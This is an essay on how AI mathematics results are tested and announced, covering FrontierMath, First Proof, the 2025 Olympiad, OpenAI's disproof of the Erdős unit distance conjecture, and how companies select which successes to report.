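OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems has not kept it ahead of Anthropic, which has no such access. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

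When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revised version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Scores from before that date, including o3's, therefore partly measured agreement with a flawed answer key.

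Those errors could help show whether a model has memorised the answer key, since a model that solves the problem itself will rarely arrive at the same wrong answer, particularly when the answer is a huge number. Epoch AI has logs of its own tests, and could count how often each company's models gave the old key's wrong answers. Even a few matches on unguessable answers would be better evidence than a 10-point gap, provided that the mistake wasn't one that any solver might make.

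A private problem may also have a solution that is already published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

Epoch AI has since built benchmarks from problems that have no answer key. It launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with a grant from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, which it named in the first line of its announcement, *FrontierMath*. The problems are unsolved, but a program called a verifier can check a proposed solution. Any company may buy access to the verifiers on the same terms. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer by July, and Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark. A buyer must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who proposed the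 problem, but the published conditions do not mention a duty to report failures.

In FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, Epoch AI sets the list of problems, the number of attempts and the budget. Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems from his catalogue that he considered significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the first runs, while four other models solved none.

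Epoch AI then gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, and the total number of problems solved rose to five. Epoch spent more than $220,000 across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and kept 3% as the official score. A company could have announced the five solved problems without mentioning the 63 unsolved ones.

### First Proof

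First Proof began with a complaint that AI companies were reporting on their own models. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the mathematicians who organised it, told Scientific American that people at those companies had written almost all the papers about using the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said.

For the first round of *First Proof*, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten lemmas from their own research and kept the proofs encrypted until the deadline. Anyone could enter with any model, and entrants ran the models themselves. The organisers did not grade the proofs or verify that the models had worked without help.

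That left the first round without an official score. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, put the number solved at around six to eight. The organisers had ruled out mathematical help from people, but OpenAI wrote that it had run its model "with limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* says that this broke the rules. It probably did, because suggesting which strategy to retry involves judging the earlier attempts. OpenAI disclosed these suggestions itself, and nobody else could have detected them.

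The organisers ran the second round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors for problems with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could discuss a problem with an AI system only through a service that kept no record of the exchange. They also had to promise not to work or consult for an AI company from March to September 2026. Before the test, the organisers tried several public models on the candidate problems, also through services that kept no data, and discarded two problems whose results followed quickly from published work.

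Each system had to consist of code that called publicly available models. The organisers ran it on their own rented computers, gave it all ten problems at once and allowed 24 hours with no further human input. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three built by academic teams. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and sent each solution to two or three expert referees. They published the referees' reports, the solutions and the logs.

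Across all four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. The best attempts at two others needed major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

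The problems were absent from the training data, but not all of the ideas behind them were. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted one problem from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by translating his earlier proof into the new setting. Several solutions copied his phrasing and labels without citing him. Schwartz had anticipated this, and wrote before the test that only a correct solution unlike his own would wildly impress him. On another problem, about random processes, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

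First Proof also takes money from AI companies. It received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and was expecting funding from Google's charitable arm. The money helps pay for creating the problems and for referees, but not for the editorial board or the directors. OpenAI was both a donor and the maker of a system under test, as it had been with FrontierMath. But First Proof named its donors in the same report as the results, and the donations gave them no access to the problems. Referees saw animal names instead of the systems' names, which would have made it hard to favour a donor, though a model's prose style might still have revealed its identity.

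The larger weakness is the small number of problems. If a system solves six of ten, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The early screening also removed problems that were easy for the public models, so the scores understate how models would do on a random sample of research lemmas. The organisers accepted only public models, so the test cannot check companies' claims about their internal ones. Abouzaid and colleagues chose this so that mathematicians would learn about models they could use.

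### The 2025 Olympiad

The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad also keep its six new problems secret, including from AI companies, until contestants sit the exam, which in 2025 took place on 15 and 16 July. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

Google DeepMind submitted its model's proofs to the Olympiad's coordinators, who graded them by the official scheme. OpenAI instead had three former medallists grade its model's proofs, required them to agree, and published the proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which is not public, because losing one point would have turned gold into silver. His objection is fair for the medal but matters less for the capability claim, since a model that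 solves five Olympiad problems with one small gap has done nearly as well as one that solves them perfectly.

The argument about timing began because OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. Joseph Myers, who has long helped run the Olympiad, reported that its coordinators generally thought companies should wait a week after the ceremony to avoid overshadowing the students. Many people accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company was not part of the official arrangement. He said it had spoken to one organiser, who asked it to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited out of respect for the Olympiad board's original request.

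Both accounts can be true, since the two companies had dealt with the organisers differently. OpenAI may have been discourteous without breaking any promise to the organisers. The timing doesn't affect whether the proofs were right, but it gave OpenAI a commercial advantage. OpenAI marked its own work, which was faster than official grading, so it got the first headlines.

The Olympiad's coordinators graded only the finished proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used or whether any person had helped. By 19 July the problems had been public for three days, and outsiders had to rely on the companies' accounts of how the models had produced their answers.

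### What each design prevents

The tests above differ in which of three problems they guard against: prior access to the answers, a company grading its own model, and selective reporting.

| Test | Prior access | Self-grading | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 result | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI's tests | Only large effects detectable | Prevented | Mostly prevented |
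| First Proof, February 2026 | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented for the systems entered |
| 2025 Olympiad, official grading | Prevented | Prevented | Not prevented |
| 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's grading | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The Olympiad fixes the number of problems, so a company can't hide the ones its model failed. But the company can still run several models and submit the best, or say nothing after a bad year. First Proof prevented this in June by committing in advance to publish everything, including the failures.

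That commitment is also why the strictest of these tests has covered only public models, while the most striking announcements of 2026 have involved internal ones. A company could let the organisers run an internal model on their own problems and publish the score and logs without releasing the model, but it would have to accept in advance that the result might be embarrassing.

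## Whether a person or the model found the proof

An internal OpenAI model produced the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture that the company announced on 20 May 2026. No independent organiser set the problem or ran the model, so almost everything known about how the proof arose comes from OpenAI and mathematicians it approached. This is still more information than is available for most showcase results, and it is enough to test Drozd's scenario and some of the milder suspicions.

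### The problem and the decisive idea

The problem is to arrange n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal pairs are 1 apart too. With a spacing of 1/5, a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Both examples come from Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

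Erdős reached about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by choosing such numbers well as the grid grows. C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ could be 0.014.

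Erdős's grid also has an algebraic description. If the point (a, b) stands for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which factor into primes much as whole numbers do. Multiplying suitable primes in different combinations produces many Gaussian integers of the same length, which give the grid its unit distances. The Gaussian integers belong to one of the simplest number fields, a large family of number systems. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to write one of its members, which is two for a + bi and more for more complicated fields.

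The natural way to generalise the grid is to take larger and larger regions of one richer field, but this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field is chosen. Sawin does the calculation in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. Someone who tried a few fields would see no gain from the more complicated ones, and so would have no reason to try an endless sequence of them.

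The model's construction keeps the size of the region and the choice of primes fixed, and lets the degree grow. The points then lie in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects them onto the plane. If f is half the degree, the number of points is at most about A^f and the number of unit pairs is at least about B^f, where A and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, a fixed exponent above 1. With A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. In the companion paper's worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

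This works only if the fields don't become too complex as their degree grows. In most sequences of fields, the added complexity would cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich's theorem from the 1960s provides sequences that avoid this problem, and number theorists had already used them to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres.

A useful hint could therefore have been very short. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. His first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. Another would be to generalise Erdős's grid, which leads quickly to number fields. Sawin supplied the next hint, to let the degree increase while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thought it would have helped a great deal, though the rest of the proof would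 probably still not have been routine.

Anyone could say all that in under a minute, and the finished proof can't rule out that someone did. But Gowers also notes that an expert can replace a short hint with trial and error. A ten-bit hint is one of only 1,024 possibilities, so it saves at most about a thousand tries. A model that can follow hundreds of unpromising leads needs such a hint less than a person does.

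### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's proof paper includes a statement on the use of AI, which cuberoot.me's *Planar Unit Distance Problem* reproduces. According to the statement, an AI system wrote out the problem, the internal model produced a solution, and an AI grading pipeline judged it very likely correct. People at OpenAI examined the solution closely only after that. They verified and rewrote it with AI assistance and sent a draft to outside experts. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had not scaffolded the model to search through proof strategies.

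OpenAI published the prompt, which contains no mathematical hint. Mitra (2026), in *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, describes it as barely more complicated than a request to solve the problem. If the model received exactly this prompt, nobody gave it a mathematical idea through the prompt. But an AI system wrote the prompt, and OpenAI hasn't published the instruction a person gave that system. The critical essay *Weaponized Miscommunication* asks for that instruction, the number of runs, and the rule for choosing the problem and output to show. Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, complains that the company also disclosed nothing about its training data.

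A general-purpose model is trained on a wide range of writing in every field, including the work on towers of number fields that the proof needed. OpenAI's description of the model as general-purpose therefore doesn't mean that it lacked specialist knowledge of number theory.

In a footnote, Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then refined the exposition through interactions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. "In one shot" means that a single run produced the whole argument, though OpenAI may have run the model more than once, as the essay *A Discovery by Accident?* points out.

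The footnote also defines "AI proof" in the companion paper as the refined file. So when Thomas Bloom writes there that the AI's original proof was completely valid, he is describing a text that people had already edited. OpenAI says the editing added references and explanations and reorganised the proofs. That is probably all it did, but someone who fills a gap while reorganising a proof has contributed mathematics, and only the first version would show whether that happened. Such a repair would still be a small contribution compared with the idea of growing degree, which the whole argument depends on.

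Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI published that first version, and nobody reports having seen full logs. cuberoot.me and *Weaponized Miscommunication* describe the raw output as public. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported on 21 May that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's train of thought. Smithsonian magazine later reported that OpenAI had not released the original. The disagreement may come from loose wording, since cuberoot.me describes a document called "Rewritten Chain of Thought" as raw reasoning.

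Editing with Codex will have removed many stylistic clues to who wrote the proof, but some clues remain in the mathematics. The model's proof controls many primes at once, although Sawin noticed on reading it that one is enough. A specialist ghostwriter would probably have known the published theorem that makes the extra primes unnecessary. The nine mathematicians couldn't work out why the proof builds its fields in steps of three, when steps of two are simpler. The proof also omits closely related earlier work. These clues are weak evidence against secret human authorship, because people write clumsy first proofs too.

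The abridged chain of thought shows a plausible route to the idea. Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto, another of the nine, found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample and moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. It reached the crucial idea in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that" and worked methodically from there. An earlier passage suggests that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, that this might be a source of counterexamples, and that "number fields deserve a closer look".

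All this would be good evidence if it came from an original log, but OpenAI rewrote the text before releasing it. Even an unedited chain of thought could be misleading. A reader commenting under *A Discovery by Accident?* describes how someone could watch a run, stop it when it went wrong and restart it from an earlier point. The remaining text would look like unbroken reasoning, even though a person had chosen its direction several times.

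The most informative evidence may be a chart of repeat runs that OpenAI did with different amounts of computing after verifying the proof. Understanding AI reports that the model succeeded about half the time with the largest computing budget. A hint given during the first run would not have helped the later ones. At a success rate of one half, four runs would produce at least one proof 94% of the time, so the first success need not have been a lucky result picked from hundreds of attempts.

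The chart also makes a memorised proof less likely, because success rose with the amount of computation, as it would if the model were searching for a proof. It is weaker evidence against training on only the decisive step, because the model would still have had to work out the rest. OpenAI produced the chart itself, and it is evidence against a hint only if the reruns used the same plain prompt and a copy of the model that had not since learned the proof.

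The companion paper establishes that the theorem is true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto writes that OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. But none of the nine mentions watching the run. Gowers writes that the model had no human help after its training beyond being given the problem, but he is passing on what he was told, and he first heard of the result from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The online reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* now lists the result as a one-shot disproof by an autonomous AI system, based on OpenAI's announcement and without an outside check that the system worked autonomously.

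### The Alexeev inference

The most specific suspicion is based on one paragraph in the companion paper. Jacob Tsimerman, also of Toronto, writes that he once worked briefly on the problem and tried to build a counterexample. He considered a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, as Boris Alexeev had suggested, but did not succeed. The commenter under *A Discovery by Accident?* says that Alexeev works for OpenAI, and concludes that a mathematician who was supervising or developing the model "already had the key insight".

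The commenter cites two papers that Alexeev co-wrote. One, from March 2026, reports OpenAI results on other Erdős problems. The other, written with Mixon and Parshall without AI, is about the unit distance problem itself. MathWorld's *Maximally Dense Unit-Distance Graph* dates the second paper to 12 February 2025 and credits it with finding the best arrangements of up to 21 points.

These papers show that Alexeev knew the problem well and had worked on OpenAI's mathematical results two months before the announcement. They don't show that he was an employee, since outsiders also co-author papers with companies, and they don't connect him with the run in May. The site cuberoot.me names only Lijie Chen, who used the model to generate the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who verified it.

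A list of contributors would have helped here, but the proof paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. When a blog named some of the researchers, Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the same blog, accepts this argument for the proof paper but compares it with the Higgs boson discovery paper, which the ATLAS Collaboration signed as a group while still listing its nearly three thousand members at the end. One reader called OpenAI's reason for leaving out the names an excuse.

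The commenter is wrong about the mathematics. Alexeev's suggestion concerned fields of bounded degree, and the proof needs the degree to grow without limit. Tsimerman thought of increasing the degree, but dropped the idea as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He is the only person on record as having had the decisive idea before the model produced the proof, and he was not involved in OpenAI's work, according to Scientific American.

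Alexeev's suggestion would still have helped a model that received it. He suggested looking for a counterexample, using number fields and varying the field. Shankar counts varying the field as one of the proof's two departures from Erdős. The model would then have had to work out the step that deterred Tsimerman.

The published prompt doesn't contain Alexeev's suggestion. The model could have got it from the training data, or from someone who knew it and steered the run, but there is no public evidence of either. The abridged chain of thought is slight evidence that the model didn't work from the suggestion. The model starts with the idea of enormous degree and arrives at number fields, whereas someone developing the suggestion would have started with number fields and then had to raise the degree. OpenAI rewrote the chain of thought, which limits how much this can prove.

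Tsimerman doesn't say when Alexeev made the suggestion. If it was before Alexeev had anything to do with OpenAI, we can learn little about the model from it. If it was in spring 2026, at least one mathematician who worked with the company was thinking about counterexamples from number fields at that time. An old e-mail might settle the date. Neither Alexeev nor OpenAI appears to have answered the comment publicly, but it contradicts the company's published statement, which says people examined the solution only after the grading pipeline had approved it.

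### Could a team of experts have found it?

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine, writes in the companion paper that mathematicians with the same range of expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had set out to look for one. She thinks they would have needed only about as much time as the nine spent reading and thinking about the AI's proof. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, Sawin says that humans didn't come up with this idea but could have.

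If Wood is right, Drozd's scenario was possible. But she adds that without the AI's proof, no one had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or to assemble or join that group. Most specialists believed the conjecture. Bloom thinks a solver had to take the problem seriously, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's opinion, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to finish.

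To stage the result, OpenAI would have had to know whom to hire before anyone had solved the problem. The obvious choice would have been geometers, who would probably have tried to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. Without inside knowledge that it was false, the company would have had to set teams to work on many famous conjectures and accept that most would fail. Each failed team would have added more people who knew about the scheme. The successful team would also have had to give up credit for a paper that Gowers would have recommended without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

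Wood may also be giving people too much credit. Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always tempts people to call it obvious, and he had tried to find a counterexample himself, though only briefly. But Litt points out that some well-known conjectures were settled by short, clever arguments that specialists had missed. He thinks such cases have been rare but expects many more. If so, a model that works through whole lists of problems would be well placed to find them.

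Later results make it harder to believe that a person secretly found the proof. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that an internal OpenAI model went on to solve ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The problems range from quantum games to the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a lattice, so a company faking the results would need specialists in several fields.

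The quantum problem had been a favourite of Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the result in 2016. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress, and that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper left off. He calls the reasoning document OpenAI released "interesting but opaque". Experts can apparently check the company's theorems more easily than they can follow how its models found them.

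### Tests that could settle it

Several tests could separate a discovery by the model from a proof by people or a discovery with hidden help.

| Test | What it could reveal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | A human proof, or hints and restarts during the run | OpenAI has published only an abridged chain of thought |
| Reruns by outsiders | Whether the model succeeds without help | No outsider has reported one; OpenAI published its own |
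| The same result from another model | Whether such a proof was within AI's reach | GPT-5.5 succeeded with a hint, and Anthropic staff report that Claude Mythos did too |
| Search for earlier publication | A proof taken from the literature | Specialists found earlier ingredients but no earlier disproof |
| Staff testimony | Help that employees knew about | OpenAI's account is that nobody helped |

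Useful logs would have to include the abandoned runs and every restart, with times, because the log of the successful run alone could hide the steering that the commenter describes. Even these logs wouldn't show whether the model had been trained on a purchased solution.

An outsider who reran the internal model would need the copy that OpenAI used in early May, because models trained since the announcement may have had the proof in their training data, and any model with web access can look it up. OpenAI could still let an outside mathematician run a saved copy offline with the original prompt. Repeated failures would put OpenAI's chart in serious doubt, while success about half the time would greatly weaken the suspicion that someone had helped during the first run.

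Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, according to Understanding AI. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so its success makes it quite believable that a stronger internal model needed no hint. It also shows that a small hidden hint would have been enough. Nobody could repeat the test under the original conditions after 20 May, because everyone who wrote a prompt knew that the conjecture was false. Bloom says such knowledge affects people too. He and others used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, and he told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

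Anthropic staff then reported that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model received the problem and developed approaches. One copy summarised these and passed them to others, which continued working independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. Litt judged Mythos's result "a bit worse".

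Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains nothing by protecting OpenAI's account, although it gains by matching the achievement. A proof by a different route is also better evidence than a repeat of the same proof, because Mythos couldn't have copied it from OpenAI's paper. If the isolated copies had no web access and the model's training ended before 20 May, this is strong evidence that AI could find such proofs in spring 2026. It doesn't show how OpenAI's own model arrived at its proof.

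Mitra gave GPT-5.5 two open problems from his own papers on wireless networks, which he thought much shallower than Erdős's unit distance problem, and imitated the style of OpenAI's prompt. The model solved neither. This would be expected if OpenAI had prepared its model for the unit distance problem, but Mitra used a different model and tried only two problems. He suggests instead that the unit distance problem is close to a large body of theory that the model had learned, while his own problems may depend on a clever elementary trick.

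The most thorough check so far has been the search for earlier publication. OpenAI had reason to take it seriously, because in October 2025 one of its executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called that claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", and in May he was one of the nine who examined the new proof. They traced its ingredients to earlier papers, some of which the AI had not credited, but they cite no earlier disproof. Such a search can miss an obscure paper, and it can't find an idea that someone had only mentioned in conversation, as Alexeev did.

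The staff testimony is consistent but comes from people with an interest in the result. Scientific American reports that the team gave the conjecture to the model about two weeks before the announcement and asked whether Erdős was right. Scott Aaronson, Chen's former teacher, writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Chen "simply gave GPT the problem". Aaronson names the model as GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas OpenAI describes an unreleased model. His post is therefore a friend's summary rather than a precise record. Chen, who ran the model, and whoever gave the instruction that produced the prompt could add the most. Each could sign an account and attach the number of runs and the first unedited output. This would take OpenAI little effort and wouldn't require it to release the model.

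## How companies choose which results to announce

OpenAI hasn't said how many Erdős problems it gave its model in the tests that produced the unit distance proof. If there were five, the model was already very good at mathematics in May. If there were a thousand and it failed on all the others, the proof is still correct, but a mathematician with a different problem should expect little help from the model.

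### How much one success shows

Suppose that a model solves each problem with probability p and that a company tries it on N problems. The expected number of successes is Np. The chance that the model fails every time is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1% and N = 300, the company can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one to announce, even though the model fails 99% of the time.

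| Chance of solving each problem | Problems tried | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

A reader who hears only about the successes can't tell these models apart, though one is 300 times as likely as another to solve the next problem.

Problems differ in difficulty and their outcomes are not independent, but the formula assumes equal difficulty and independence. For a given average p, unequal difficulty makes at least one success more likely, because most of the chance comes from a few easy problems. Shared weaknesses make it less likely, because a model that lacks a technique will fail on every problem that needs it.

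A company can also raise p by choosing its targets well. The ideal problem is known to be hard but has a solution within reach. OpenAI found one in the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and is about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the company timed the proof to coincide with the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof was short and needed few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that such problems survive because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty.

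Trying one problem many times has the same effect as trying many problems. A model that succeeds on 10% of its runs has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once in twenty runs. OpenAI published its prompt for the cycle double cover proof, in which it told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and work for at least eight hours before giving up. These instructions cover one run, and the prompt doesn't show how many runs there were.

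### Ten "open" problems that already had answers

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems when he noticed Problem 339, which seemed too straightforward to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which found a paper that already contained the answer. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

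Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others, and that the problems had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected that it was badly misleading, because GPT-5 had only found published work that he had missed.

Mathematicians normally call a problem open if nobody has solved it. On Bloom's site, it meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Minor Erdős problems are often open only in Bloom's sense, because a solution may go unnoticed or appear in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Google's Gemini later found the answer to Problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

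The phrase "found solutions" was also ambiguous, because it can mean working solutions out or looking them up. The Decoder points out that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI used the phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

Sawhney's way of choosing problems made the misunderstanding worse. He looked for ones that seemed too easy to be open, which is a sensible way to find forgotten papers, but those problems are the least useful as evidence that a model can do new mathematics.

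Weil deleted his post, and the other researchers deleted or amended most of theirs and admitted the mistake. They withdrew the claim that GPT-5 had solved unsolved problems but still held that it was good at searching the literature, which Terence Tao considered the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. By Sawhney's account, ChatGPT had told him about the earlier paper. OpenAI's staff left the earlier authors out. Some critics overcorrected by blaming the model, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own.

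By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches. Scientific American counted at least two that a model had solved with an original proof and little human input. The total alone is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics the models had done.

### Ten results for $2,000

OpenAI's announcement of 1 August 2026 was much stronger, because this time the proofs were new. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. One of them lowers the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of many dimensions. For another, Astra constructed a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetry) that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. This settled the question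 of whether every group is sofic.

When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open mathematics problems, it didn't say how many it had tried. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed the omission the same day and also asked for the prompts. Noam Brown of OpenAI then wrote, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes. He didn't say how many attempts had failed, but he added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and might have solved some of the unsolved ones with a larger budget.

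The missing count also affects the price. OpenAI said that the tokens (the units of text it charges for) needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol rates. That is about $200 per result, though Willison read the $2,000 as the cost of each one. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) describes the $2,000 as the cost of the successful solutions.

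Someone who doesn't know in advance which problems a model can solve has to pay for the failures as well. The expected cost of a success is the cost of each attempt divided by the success rate, so at $200 an attempt and a 1% success rate, it is $20,000. Epoch AI's official run of GPT-6 Astra on 68 Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, including failures, and solved two, or about $10,000 per solution.

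Mathematicians complained more about attribution than about the unreported failures. OpenAI had initially said the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

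Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. He called the omissions deliberate and systematic and said they pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step in the result on groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. But he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the trouble on a "big PR machine" trying to sound impressive.

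OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper within the week and reworded the announcement to say only that each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

Anyone can check Miller's claim that the argument is his by comparing the two papers. His claim that the omission was deliberate is harder to establish, because a language model can reproduce an argument without naming its source, even if nobody intended it to. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because people prepared the manuscripts, and that job includes searching for the origin of a proof's main idea. The article's headline attributes the misconduct charge to "experts", but in the text only Miller makes it.

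The original wording is misleading without being plainly false. Harvey reports that Astra's sphere-packing bound was the first improvement to that limit since 1978, but mathematicians had developed a tool for improving it in the meantime. A reader who hears that nobody had made progress for decades will conclude that the model did all the work alone. This inflates the achievement in the same way as not disclosing the number of attempts, by making each success look less likely than it was.

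Levent Alpöge of Anthropic raised another doubt within 24 hours, when he reported that Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus said that OpenAI hadn't even run a control, meaning a test of an existing model on the same problems. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of them too, and that the announcement reflected a concerted effort to get results more than a leap in ability. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI should have given Sol a similar budget, and supposed that it didn't because the result would have been worse marketing.

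Alpöge works for a competitor, but the proofs can be checked like any others. Fable's score of five out of ten is harder to interpret. OpenAI picked the ten problems from those Astra had solved, so they were already known to be within reach of an AI, and the score doesn't imply that Fable could solve half of all major open problems. The selection also guaranteed Astra ten out of ten, while even an equally good model would normally score lower, so the result doesn't show that Fable was half as good as Astra. A fair comparison would also include the problems on which Astra failed, since Fable might have solved some of those.

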